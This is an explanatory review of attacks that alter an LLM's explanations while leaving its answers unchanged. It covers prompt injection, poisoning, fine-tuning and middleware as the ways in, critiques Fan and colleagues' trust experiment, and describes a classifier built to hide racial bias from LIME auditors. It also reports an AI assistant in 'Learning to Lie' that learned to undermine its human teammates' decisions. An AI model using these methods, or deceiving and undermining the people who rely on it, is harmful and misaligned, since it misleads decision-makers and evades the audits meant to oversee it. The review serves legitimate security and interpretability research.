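# Attacks that manipulate an LLM's explanations while leaving its answers unchanged

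## How an LLM's explanation reaches its reader

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many products that use LLMs to help people make decisions show both an answer, such as a prediction or a recommendation, and an explanation that gives reasons for it. People often judge the answer by the explanation, so an attacker may have a reason to tamper with the explanation alone. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, use the term "adversarial explanation attack" for changing the explanation, but not the answer, to shift how much the reader trusts the answer. The paper studies readers who keep trusting a wrong answer, but the same tampering could also make a reader distrust a correct one.

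Suppose a hospital has bought an LLM assistant for its emergency doctors. A doctor enters notes on a 61-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness. The assistant suggests pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and gives its reasons in a paragraph below: she had a knee operation two weeks ago, her pulse is 112 and her left calf is swollen. An attacker who wanted the doctor to dismiss the clot could leave the diagnosis unchanged but delete the operation from the paragraph and add a remark that the evidence is weak. If the assistant had wrongly suggested a panic attack, the attacker could leave that diagnosis unchanged and add a guideline that seems to support it.

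### From training data to the screen

The explanation pipeline is everything that shapes that paragraph before the doctor reads it. It begins with the training data. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, explains that developers train general-purpose models mostly on public text, such as news sites, blogs, social media and code repositories. The provider (the company that trains the model) picks the sources, but anyone who publishes on the open web has a little influence too, because the provider may collect their pages. Providers then usually train the model further on human ratings of its responses. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives this step as one reason models write coherent, human-sounding explanations.

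Most hospitals and software suppliers start with an existing model, sometimes from a public repository such as Hugging Face, rather than training one from scratch. They may then fine-tune it, or train it further on examples from their own field. Anyone who fine-tunes the model, whether the provider, the supplier, or a stranger who uploaded it to the repository, can change how it writes in every later response, including the kinds of evidence it mentions and how confident the wording is.

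When the doctor presses the button, the assistant's software assembles a request. Moia and colleagues describe the application as an intermediary that turns the user's input into a query, collects and processes the response, and presents the result. The request opens with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the operator (here, the hospital or its supplier). These instructions can set the length and tone of the paragraph and the kind of reason it should contain. Fan and colleagues illustrate the threat with two products, one of which is a clinical tool that keeps its prompt templates and explanation style in one central configuration. A single edit there would change the paragraph for every doctor in the hospital, and they would normally not see it being made.

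The software may also add retrieved documents, such as a treatment guideline, earlier records or the referral letter. The operator chooses which collection to search, but the people who write the documents decide what they contain. If the software also searches the web, these people include the writers of web pages. They can all add text to the model's input without an account on the hospital's systems.

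The model then generates the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the text before it. Whoever runs the model controls its version, its settings and any filters on its output. Under most settings, the model chooses tokens partly at random, so the same notes can produce a differently worded paragraph the next day. A doctor who notices new wording therefore has very little evidence that anyone interfered.

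The response may return through a relay, a service that forwards requests to a model provider and sends back the responses, or through a gateway that the hospital runs for the same purpose. The relay's owner can alter both requests and responses because the relay handles them as readable text. In the doctor's browser, an extension with permission to change pages lets its developer replace the explanation after it arrives, and the hospital may not know the extension is installed. Finally, the operator's interface code can shorten the explanation, put one phrase in bold or hide part of the text behind a button.

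Where an attacker intervenes along this route affects how easily they can keep the answer fixed. Changes to the training data, the model or the prompt affect generation, which often produces the answer as well as the explanation. Even a harmless change can disturb the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, notes that just asking for an explanation can hurt a model's predictive performance. A relay or an extension edits finished text, so it can leave the line with the diagnosis alone. But it reaches only the people whose traffic passes through it, whereas a poisoned model reaches everyone who uses it.

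### Three ways to produce an explanation

The doctor sees a diagnosis with reasons underneath. Software can produce this display in three ways, and the doctor may not be able to tell from the screen which one the supplier chose.

**Reasoning before the answer.** The model writes out steps and then gives a diagnosis that follows from them. This is called chain of thought, or visible reasoning when the product shows it to the reader. It was originally meant to help models solve problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), an early paper on the technique, calls interpretability "just a side effect". Because the steps come first, they can influence the answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) conjectured for this reason that they are more likely to reveal how the model decides.

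That conjecture holds only some of the time. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small open models on four yes-or-no tasks and tried to predict each final answer from the model's internal activations just before the first word of reasoning. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. When they pushed the activations towards the wrong answer, the models often switched to it and sometimes invented facts to support it, in one case claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

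The same experiments show that an attacker who alters a model's reasoning before it answers risks changing the answer as well. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Misleading reasoning changed far more, and on one task (spotting anachronisms) it flipped over half the answers of every model. So a model may follow bad reasoning even when it doesn't need any reasoning to reach its answer.

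In a **justification after the answer**, the model first gives a diagnosis, such as "pulmonary embolism", and then writes its reasons with both the case and the diagnosis in its context. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) calls this order predict-then-explain and points out that the explanation then has no influence on the answer, at least when the model always takes the most likely next token. The explanation may still draw on whatever produced the answer, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

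**A separate call can explain a fixed answer.** The software sends a new request containing the case and a diagnosis, and asks for reasons in favour of that diagnosis. The diagnosis may come from an earlier call, a different model or a person. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the prompt gave a Llama model a target answer, correct or incorrect, and a style of argument, and the model wrote two to five sentences supporting that answer. A supplier might choose this design for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a uniform house style. It is also the most convenient design for an attacker, because the answer is already settled before the model starts writing the explanation.

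### Why the text does not show whether it is faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that readers easily confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the answer. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they warn that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case when someone takes it for the model's real reasoning. They also say that faithfulness comes in degrees.

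Suppose two assistants print the same paragraph about the operation, the pulse and the calf. The first assistant's diagnosis would change if the operation were removed from the notes. The second's depends on the patient's age, which the paragraph never mentions, and would stay the same without the operation. The doctor can use her medical knowledge to judge whether the reasons support a clot, but not to work out which assistant she is using, because the difference lies in how each one behaves on other inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

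Testing whether an explanation reflects what influenced the answer requires changing the input and seeing how the answer changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three models from 2023 and 2024, using 30 medical exam questions. They score each detail in a question on its causal effect and its explanation-implied effect. The causal effect is how much the model's distribution of answers shifts when the detail changes, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old. The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations present the detail as having mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two sets of scores, so a value of 1 means that the explanations stress details in line with their influence.

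One question concerned a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but its explanations, though medically sensible, never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less. Across all the medical questions, the three models scored between 0.30 and 0.50. These scores are very uncertain because there were so few questions, and the 90% interval for Claude ran from 0.01 to 0.59.

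More recent work is kinder to the models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and cases on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer and some non-medical subjects. A predictor (another LLM) saw a case, the model's answer and a similar case with at most two details changed. It then guessed the model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

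(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% to about 37%. But 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. Mayne and colleagues also swapped in explanations by an outside model that had given the same answer, and the average score for each model family fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They read the drop as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings, which seems fair. But the drop is small, which suggests that any capable model that knew the case and the answer could have supplied most of the useful information. The doctor might find an outside model's explanation nearly as informative as the original, and would presumably have trouble telling them apart.

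These are averages, so a reader can't use them to work out which paragraph on the screen is misleading. Visible reasoning does not obviously help. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people with university degrees read the reasoning that two models had written for simple maths problems. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would, if removed, change a marked sentence. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The test covered links between steps, not the link from the steps to the answer, but participants could easily follow the material.

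Even researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness tests, describes them all as proxies whose conclusions can vary with the task and the model. An unfaithful explanation is also poor evidence of an attack, because models produce such explanations without any interference. An attack requires a deliberate change by someone who wants to influence the reader's trust.

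### Prompt injection, data poisoning, malicious fine-tuning and middleware

Prompt injection means inserting unauthorized instructions into the text a model reads. It is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's notes and any retrieved documents as one continuous text, and nothing reliably separates what it should obey from what it should only read. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in a document, a web page or the output of a tool (a program the model can call). In the hospital, a referral letter could include a sentence with instructions for how the model should present its reasons.

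Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the model if the provider, or a supplier who fine-tunes it, collects the planted examples and trains on them. Moia and colleagues also use the term for planting documents in a retrieval database, which the model reads when answering a question but which have no lasting effect on it.

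In malicious fine-tuning, an attacker trains an existing model further to implant a behaviour. The attacker needs either a copy of the model or access to a service that fine-tunes it, and then has to get the altered model into use, for instance by uploading it to a public repository or by replacing the copy that an operator already runs.

Middleware is software between the model and the reader that can read or alter requests and responses. Examples include relays, gateways, and plug-ins that process the response before it appears. Most middleware does routine work such as billing, logging, filtering or converting formats. But a dishonest owner, or an outsider who takes control of the middleware, can rewrite the model's explanation without access to the model.

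## The formal threat model and its assumptions

In Fan and colleagues' model, an AI system receives a case x and returns an answer y together with an explanation e. A person reads both and makes a decision, which may or may not follow y. In the hospital example, x is the doctor's notes, y is "pulmonary embolism", e is the paragraph underneath, and the decision might be whether to order a scan. The attacker wants the person to accept y when y is wrong.

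The attacker controls only the framing of the explanation and cannot change x, y or the options on the screen. The explanation must also be grammatical and suit the context. Fan and colleagues represent the framing as a strategy s with four parts: reasoning mode, evidence type, communication style and presentation format. In their running example, an assistant recommends investment option A. It might compare A to a diversified basket, or explain that it would have recommended option B to a more cautious client. It might also cite a finance journal or give a formula, flatter the client or sympathise, and add a chart. Including the plain baseline for each part, there are seven reasoning modes, three evidence types, three communication styles and two presentation formats, which makes 126 possible strategies.

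The four parts are manageable for an experiment, but a real attacker could do more. For example, anyone who can rewrite the doctor's paragraph can also delete the knee operation, which the four parts don't cover because it removes a fact without changing the style. The line between answer and explanation is also unclear for confidence levels. One of the seven reasoning modes is to admit uncertainty, and the example gives only 65% confidence in option A. In a paragraph of prose, that figure is part of the explanation. If a product printed it beside the recommendation, most people would probably call it part of the answer, and an attacker who changed it would break the threat model's rule that the answer stays the same.

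### The trust miscalibration gap

Fan and colleagues measure an attack's success by how much it moves the reader's trust:

ΔT(q, s) = E_u[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E_u[T(u, q, e_B(q))]

Here q is a task, u is a reader, and T is the reader's rating, from 1 to 7, of their willingness to rely on the answer. The attacker's explanation is e_A, the benign one is e_B, and E_u is the mean over readers. If doctors gave a diagnosis a mean rating of 3.2 with the benign explanation and 4.4 with the attacker's, the gap would be 1.2. The attacker looks for the strategy that produces the largest gap on tasks where the answer is wrong. Because T is a self-reported rating, the gap doesn't measure whether readers act on the answer.

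The February 2026 version of the paper describes the gap inconsistently. The abstract describes it as the difference in trust between correct and incorrect outputs under adversarial explanations, while the introduction describes it as how often people keep trusting incorrect outputs. The formula itself compares two explanations of the same task.

These definitions can give very different numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that readers give a mean rating of 5.0 to right answers with benign explanations, 3.5 to wrong answers with benign explanations, and 4.9 to wrong answers with manipulated explanations. If we hold the wrong answer fixed and change only the explanation, the gap is +1.4, and a large positive gap means the attack succeeded. If we instead compare wrong answers that have manipulated explanations with right answers that have benign ones, the gap is −0.1, and a gap near zero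 means the attack succeeded.

Fan and colleagues' experiment made the second comparison. Its benign condition paired a correct answer with a valid explanation, and its adversarial condition paired an incorrect answer with an explanation built on the same template. Because the answer changed along with the explanation, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the error. A direct test of the threat model would need a third group of readers who see the wrong answers with ordinary explanations.

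### Two scenarios and their cited support

Fan and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the first, an attacker manipulates a clinical tool's central templates through prompt injection or malicious fine-tuning. In the second, a financial assistant shows its explanations in a web interface, and middleware can intercept and rewrite them but cannot change the model's logits, the scores it uses to pick each next token.

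The restriction on logits constrains the attacker less than it seems to, because software that can rewrite the sentence under a recommendation can usually rewrite the recommendation too, without touching the model. So in the financial scenario, the answer stays the same either because the attacker chooses not to change it or because it reaches the screen by a different path from the explanation.

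In the clinical scenario, Fan and colleagues write that their attack holds the model fixed, yet they list malicious fine-tuning and data poisoning among the ways to carry it out, and both change the model. An attacker who uses either method has to alter how the model writes without altering what it concludes, and the paper does not test whether this is possible.

The works the paper cites are good evidence that outsiders can influence what a model writes, but they do not test attacks that change the explanation and leave the answer unchanged, so the paper's attack vectors remain assumptions. For adversarial prompting, the February version cites a paper on automated prompt injection and another on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its provider's rules. For fine-tuning and poisoning, it cites a benchmark of poisoning with trigger phrases and the same jailbreak paper. For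 middleware, it cites an analysis of prompt injection and a paper on jailbreaking ChatGPT through role-play, though neither title concerns software that rewrites finished responses. A later version relies on a jailbreak paper, an instruction-tuning paper and a survey of retrieval systems.

### Where the fixed answer comes from

Fan and colleagues seem to overstate their novelty when they say that no earlier work had examined whether an attacker could manipulate people's judgement purely through the framing of explanations. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had already used models of human behaviour to craft explanations that nudged people towards chosen decisions, often without their noticing anything odd. Fan and colleagues' work is newer in its focus on free-form text from LLMs.

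The idea of attacking an explanation while keeping the answer comes from earlier research on feature attribution, which scores each detail of the input by how much it contributed to the answer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that wants to sell a biased classifier for decisions such as bail or credit. Customers and regulators may query the classifier before they approve it, and they will inspect it with LIME or SHAP, two popular attribution tools.

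Both tools work by probing. LIME takes one case, makes many copies with random noise in the details, and asks the classifier for its answer to each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients in the formula are the explanation. SHAP does something similar, but replaces some of the details with typical values from background data. Slack and colleagues noticed that the altered copies look quite unlike real cases, so a classifier can learn to recognise when someone is probing it. Their attack has four steps:

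1. Build the biased classifier, b. For data on criminal defendants, b predicts high risk if the defendant is African American and low risk otherwise.
2. Build a harmless classifier, h, that decides from an invented feature with no correlation to race.
3. Make altered copies of real records, and train a detector to tell the copies from the originals.
4. Sell the combination, which returns b(x) when x looks real and h(x) when it looks like a copy.

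A court that enters a real defendant's data gets the racist answer. When a regulator runs LIME on the same defendant, h answers most of LIME's queries, so the explanation describes h and leaves race out. Slack and colleagues tested this attack on the records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and on data about neighbourhood crime and German loans. They report that the tools did not flag race or gender as an important feature for any test case.

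The attack leaves answers unchanged only to the extent that the detector is accurate. If the detector misclassifies a real defendant as a copy, the court receives h's answer instead of b's.

Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, present a later attack, Makrut, which modifies a model to mislead LIME. Unlike the previous attack, it exploits the difference between hard labels (the class the model picks) and soft labels (its score for each class). A loan model whose score for approval falls from 90% to 60% still approves the loan, so scores can vary considerably without changing the decision. Makrut can make every explanation uninformative, hide the features that drive an unfair model, or produce a chosen explanation when a trigger pattern appears in the input. Hegde and colleagues add that users cannot rely on LIME even if they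 can verify that the responses come from the model being explained.

Other attacks directly change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A research overview from DFKI, the German AI research centre, describes how small, carefully chosen changes to the weights can alter explanations "without significantly changing predictions". The word "significantly" leaves room for some change, so whether the answers stay the same has to be measured rather than assumed. According to *eXIAA* (2025), which proposes a less demanding attack on image classifiers, earlier attacks got little attention because they require access to the model, the ability to modify its weights or several separate steps.

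The threat model for an LLM differs from the one for LIME in the attacker's goal and in the inputs the attacker can exploit. Slack and colleagues' attacker owns the classifier and wants to keep its answers, so preserving them is the whole purpose of the attack. Fan and colleagues' attacker instead exploits errors that the model happens to make. LIME also sends the classifier its own queries, which the attacker can treat differently from ordinary inputs. An LLM that writes its answer and explanation in one response receives no such separate queries.

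### Which attack vectors can keep the answer fixed

It helps to write the response as a product of probabilities. When the model gives its answer first and explains afterwards, the probability of a particular answer and explanation is

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

The probability that a model gives a particular answer and explanation is the probability of the answer given the case, multiplied by the probability of the explanation given the case and the answer. An attacker who changes only the second factor changes the explanations without changing how likely each answer is.

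When the model writes out reasoning r before it answers, and the reader sees r as the explanation, the order is reversed:

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Now the answer depends on the text the attacker wants to change. Suppose the hospital's model starts from the operation in 80% of its responses and then concludes "embolism" 95% of the time. In the other 20%, it starts from the patient's anxiety and concludes "embolism" 40% of the time. Overall, it concludes "embolism" in 84% of responses (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4). If an attacker who wants the explanation to focus on anxiety gets the model to start there 70% of the time, that figure falls to about 57%, so the attack changes many of the diagnoses as well as the explanations.

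Tampering with a model's visible reasoning before it answers can also change the answer, depending on how much the model uses that reasoning. In Cox and colleagues' tests, misleading reasoning changed many answers, so such tampering is a poor way to manipulate an explanation while keeping the answer fixed.

Even when the answer comes first, the formula allows the explanation to change alone but doesn't guarantee it. An injected instruction i is already in the model's input while it writes the answer, so the two factors become p(y | x, i) and p(e | x, y, i). The attack keeps the answer only if p(y | x, i) stays close to p(y | x). Fine-tuning and data poisoning can also change the answer. The exception is a product that makes a separate call for the explanation, where an attacker who can reach only that call cannot change the answer.

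An attacker who edits only the explanation in a finished response leaves the answer unchanged, but must first find where the answer ends and the explanation begins. This is easy when the two arrive in separate fields and harder when they share a paragraph. In a chat, the edit could also affect later answers, because the software normally sends earlier turns back to the model with each new question. If a relay alters an explanation and the software stores the altered text, that text becomes part of the model's input for the next answer. A browser extension that changes only the display avoids this.

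What counts as an unchanged answer depends on the attack vector. If the attacker edits a response in transit, a tester can compare that response before and after the edit. If the attacker alters the prompt or trains the model, a single comparison proves little, because the model may give a different answer on a second run even without an attack. The tester has to run the same cases many times with and without the attack and compare how often each answer appears.

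### How much harm a fixed answer allows

If the attacker cannot create errors, the harm depends on how many errors the model makes already. Take an illustrative 1,000 cases in which 10% of the answers are wrong. With benign explanations, people accept half of these 100 wrong answers. With manipulated explanations, they accept 70%. That gives 20 more wrong decisions, on the assumption that anyone who rejects a wrong answer goes on to decide correctly:

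extra wrong decisions = cases × share of wrong answers × rise in acceptance

This attack does less harm as the model becomes more accurate, even without a defense. If the model improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, the same manipulation adds 4 wrong decisions.

An attacker can also use explanations to make readers reject right answers. Suppose readers normally accept 90% of right answers and a manipulated explanation lowers this to 70%. The shift is 20 percentage points, as before, but it now applies to nearly every case because nearly all the answers are right.

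| Share of answers that are wrong | Extra wrong answers accepted | Extra right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 180 |
| 2% | 4 | 196 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the harm, because a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may still order the scan that confirms it. Even so, the more accurate the model, the more an attacker gains by making users distrust correct answers rather than trust wrong ones.

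This calculation also assumes that the attacker knows which answers are wrong. Fan and colleagues' attacker picks the strategy that works best on tasks where the answer is wrong, and the researchers chose the wrong answers themselves in their experiment. A real attacker may not know which ones are wrong. If they made all 1,000 explanations more persuasive, people would accept the 20 extra wrong answers, but they would accept more right ones too. If acceptance of right answers rose from 90% to 95%, readers would make 45 more good decisions and be better off on balance. So the attacker needs some way to find the errors, or an interest in one kind of answer whether it is right or not, as a fund manager might have in a particular fund. An attacker who only wants readers to distrust a good model does not need to find the errors, because almost any answer will do as a target.

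Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, study an attacker with this last aim, though their attacker changes the answers. They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with help from an image classifier that was 96% accurate. In 5 of the first 16 photographs, they added noise that made the classifier name the wrong species. The classifier then got all of the next ten photographs, which were unaltered, right. People relied on it less in those ten if the earlier errors were on birds that most people find easy to identify than if the errors were on randomly chosen photographs.

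The effect of timing was small. It explained about 2% of the variation in reliance, and the difference in reported trust was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). All four groups saw attacks, so the experiment could not measure how much the errors reduced reliance overall. The results do suggest that distrust can carry over to later, correct answers. Lu and colleagues did not test whether weak explanations could cause the same distrust without any visible errors.

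### Why not simply change the answer?

An attacker with access to the response could often do more harm by changing the answer. In the example above, if people accept half of all wrong answers, the attacker could turn 40 right answers into wrong ones and cause the same 20 extra errors without having to persuade anyone. They could also choose which answers to change, instead of waiting for the model to make a mistake.

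The usual reply is that people check answers more often than explanations. An answer usually comes from a short list, so software can log it, compare it with a second model's answer, and later check it against the outcome, such as whether a scan shows a clot. There is no comparable test for explanations, since honest explanations of the same case differ from one run to the next. In *Interpretation Attacks*, Bhatanagar (2026) similarly claims that audits centred on outputs are poorly suited to catching manipulated explanations. The claim is plausible, but Bhatanagar argues from deployment scenarios, not from a count of what operators log and review. Many operators presumably store the whole response, which would at least let an investigator recover the altered text afterwards.

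Readers also do some of the checking. In an earlier paper, *Position* (2025), Fan, Zhang and Yuan argue that people's trust in an AI system depends mainly on its accuracy, so an attack that causes wrong predictions also drives users away. Lu and colleagues likewise treat the risk of exposure as a drawback of every attack. But an attacker can reduce that risk by choosing when to strike, and one who changes answers sparingly may be able to continue for quite a while. Lu and colleagues built an algorithm that estimates a person's current trust and decides whether to attack the next task. In *Learning to Lie*, a hostile AI assistant on a trivia team with three people learned how its teammates' trust rose and fell, and used this to damage the team's decisions.

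The threat model is more plausible when the attacker cannot change the answer or does not want to. A bank might use a conventional scoring model to make lending decisions and an LLM only to write the reasons. Someone who tampers with the LLM's prompt can then change every explanation without changing any decisions. The operator may also be the attacker, as in Slack and colleagues' scenario. A firm whose assistant recommends the firm's own fund is happy with the answer and only wants clients to believe it. The objection still mostly applies to a relay owner who can edit the whole response. Such an attacker has a good reason to leave the answer alone mainly when someone is comparing it with a second source.

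## Experiments on whether readers trust manipulated explanations

An attack that changes only the explanation depends on readers responding to it. Fan and colleagues tested this on 205 adults from a US university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant worked through 40 exam-style questions from MMLU, a common test of AI models' academic and professional knowledge, and saw an AI's answer and a short explanation with each one. Ten of the answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong and had explanations that supported them with some combination of reasoning, evidence, tone and format.

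Participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7, then chose the main reason for their rating: the explanation, their own knowledge, their attitude to AI or something else. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, wrote the explanations. Smaller models checked that each explanation had the intended style, and one of them also estimated how trustworthy people would find it. The researchers removed the explanations with the lowest estimates and any that contained made-up facts.

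### How well readers told right answers from wrong ones

Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of trials. In those trials, the mean rating was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim that readers trust adversarial and benign explanations almost equally. Participants who relied on their own knowledge rated wrong answers lower (4.47) than right ones (5.76). Those who cited their attitude to AI gave low ratings to both wrong answers (4.03) and right ones (3.98).

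Over all trials, readers rated wrong answers 0.37 points lower than right ones (the paper's tables imply means of about 4.4 and 4.8). Individual ratings varied so much that this gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. So readers noticed some difference on average, but they would be a poor safeguard.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of question:

| Questions | Wrong answer, framed explanation | Right answer, valid explanation | Difference |
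|---|---|---|---|
| Low difficulty | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium difficulty | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| High difficulty | 4.72 | 4.52 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
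| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

(Another version of the paper gives 3.82 and 4.92 for politics and history.)

People mostly caught the errors on easy questions. On hard questions, and on questions about medicine and business, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that people rely on the explanation when they cannot check the answer themselves. This is plausible, but the study classified questions as hard based on difficulty scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o and did not measure how many people could answer them.

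The reversal in medicine is the most worrying result for the hospital example, but it is also one of the less reliable ones. Each participant saw only ten right answers across all subjects, about two of them in medicine, so a few right answers that happened to look odd could have lowered the mean for the whole subject.

### What the framing contributed

Since the answer changed along with the explanation, the overall gap combines two effects:

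−0.37 = effect of the error + effect of the framing

The experiment cannot show whether the framing made wrong answers more convincing, because that depends on how wrong answers with ordinary explanations would have scored, which it did not measure. If they would have scored a full point below right answers, the framing raised their score by 0.63 points and the attack worked fairly well. If they would have scored only 0.37 points below, the framing had no effect, and an LLM arguing for a wrong answer in its usual style would have misled people just as much.

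It is unclear how plain the benign explanations were. They have no framing strategy in the formal definition, but both conditions use the same template in the description of the experiment.

The paper comes closest to testing framing when it breaks down ratings by four aspects of style, each with a plain baseline. Explanations with citations and statistics beat plain conceptual arguments in nearly every subject. The baseline neutral tone beat flattery and sympathy in most subjects. Visual emphasis helped in mathematics and made little difference elsewhere. The mode of reasoning hardly mattered in biology and medicine, but analogies, examples and feature-by-feature reasons did better in business, politics, social science and mathematics. These results suggest that an attacker would gain mainly from adding citations and could leave the tone and layout unchanged. But the breakdown pools different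 questions within each subject, so it does not compare framed and plain explanations of the same wrong answer.

The paper also ranks combinations of the four parts by how much they raised trust relative to the benign condition. The best one used citations and statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, and scored +0.91. The worst combined an analogy or example with a formula, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, and scored −3.51. Replacing the analogy or example with feature-by-feature reasons, while keeping the other three parts, gives a score of +0.78. One change of style is unlikely to explain a jump of more than four points on a seven-point scale. There were 5,659 ratings of wrong answers and 126 possible combinations, an average of about 45 ratings per combination. Chance and the choice of questions probably explain much of the ranking.

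### Problems with the headline comparison

The figures of 4.53 and 4.59 come only from trials in which participants, after seeing the answer, named the explanation as their reason. The two figures may therefore describe different people. Someone who knows the subject may credit their own knowledge when the AI is right, but doubt themselves and credit the explanation when it is wrong. The share of trials in which participants cited their own knowledge did fall, from 24.6% for right answers to 19.9% for wrong ones, while the share citing their attitude to AI rose from 10.6% to 14.4%. The share citing the explanation barely changed, but some people could have left that group while others joined it. The 0.37-point gap over all trials avoids this problem and is the better summary.

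A non-significant difference (p = 0.28) does not prove that the two means are equal. But a later version of the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.18 for the difference, so a gap of more than a fifth of a point is unlikely within this subset.

Dropping the least convincing texts also raised the ratings, though a competent attacker would presumably drop them too. The results therefore apply to selected texts, and a model that writes explanations live, without this selection, might get lower ratings.

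Participants also did not have to answer the questions themselves, and lost nothing if they trusted a wrong answer. The survey discouraged looking things up by warning anyone who left the page and excluding nine people who did so more than five times, whereas a doctor can open the patient's record or order a test. On the other hand, three quarters of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and people might be less suspicious of a product that is usually right. Fan and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound for more complex settings, but some of these differences suggest the effect would be smaller there and others suggest it would be larger.

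Trust declined slightly during the session, by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over all 40. The paper also reports that trust fell from 4.1 after one detected attack to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row, but it counts any rating of 1 to 3 as a detection. The drop therefore mostly shows that people who have just given ten low ratings tend to give another, as would a participant who distrusted every explanation.

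Finally, the experiment shows how people react to such explanations, but it did not involve an attack on a pipeline.

### Changing feature scores while the prediction stays fixed

Li and Yin isolated the effect of the explanation much better, although their explanations were scores and not prose. They also recorded participants' decisions. Each participant judged one of four things: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, whether a text is biased, or whether a text is toxic. For each case, participants saw the AI's prediction and a score for how much each detail or word had contributed to it. Everyone saw the same prediction for a given case, but some people saw scores from SHAP or LIME and others saw manipulated scores.

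To manipulate the scores, Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people and trained a small neural network, H, to predict what a person would decide. Its inputs were the case x, the AI's prediction y and the explanation e. In testing it was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then used it in reverse. For each case they picked the decision they wanted, started from random scores, and adjusted the scores in small steps to solve

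minimise over e′: loss(H(x, y, e′), target decision)

The loss is small when the network predicts that people will make the target decision. The new scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's prediction, so that the explanation would not openly contradict it. This attacker needs records of how people respond to explanations, but does not need access to the AI model.

The targets were discriminatory. In the income task, for example, the attack pushed people to say that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. In the reoffending task, it pushed them to say that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. These targets did not depend on the AI's prediction, so the scores had to make people accept the prediction in some cases and reject it in others, whereas Fan and colleagues' experiment covers only acceptance.

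Li and Yin measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false positive rates and in false negative rates. In the income task, a false positive is someone participants wrongly judged to earn more than $50,000. Manipulated scores significantly increased unfairness in false positive rates in the income and reoffending tasks, and marginally increased it in the toxicity task. They significantly increased unfairness in false negative rates in the bias task. The attack therefore had a clear effect on three of the eight measures. In each task, 65 to 92 people saw manipulated scores. This is good evidence that altered explanations can change decisions, but not that an attacker can reliably steer them.

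People mostly did not notice the manipulation. Those who saw manipulated scores rated them about as transparent, useful and easy to understand as others rated real ones. One reason may be that real scores do not always match the AI's prediction closely either. In the reoffending task, the sum of the scores correlated with the prediction at 0.38 for manipulated explanations, 0.40 for LIME and 0.97 for SHAP, so a reader used to LIME would have seen nothing unusual in the manipulated version.

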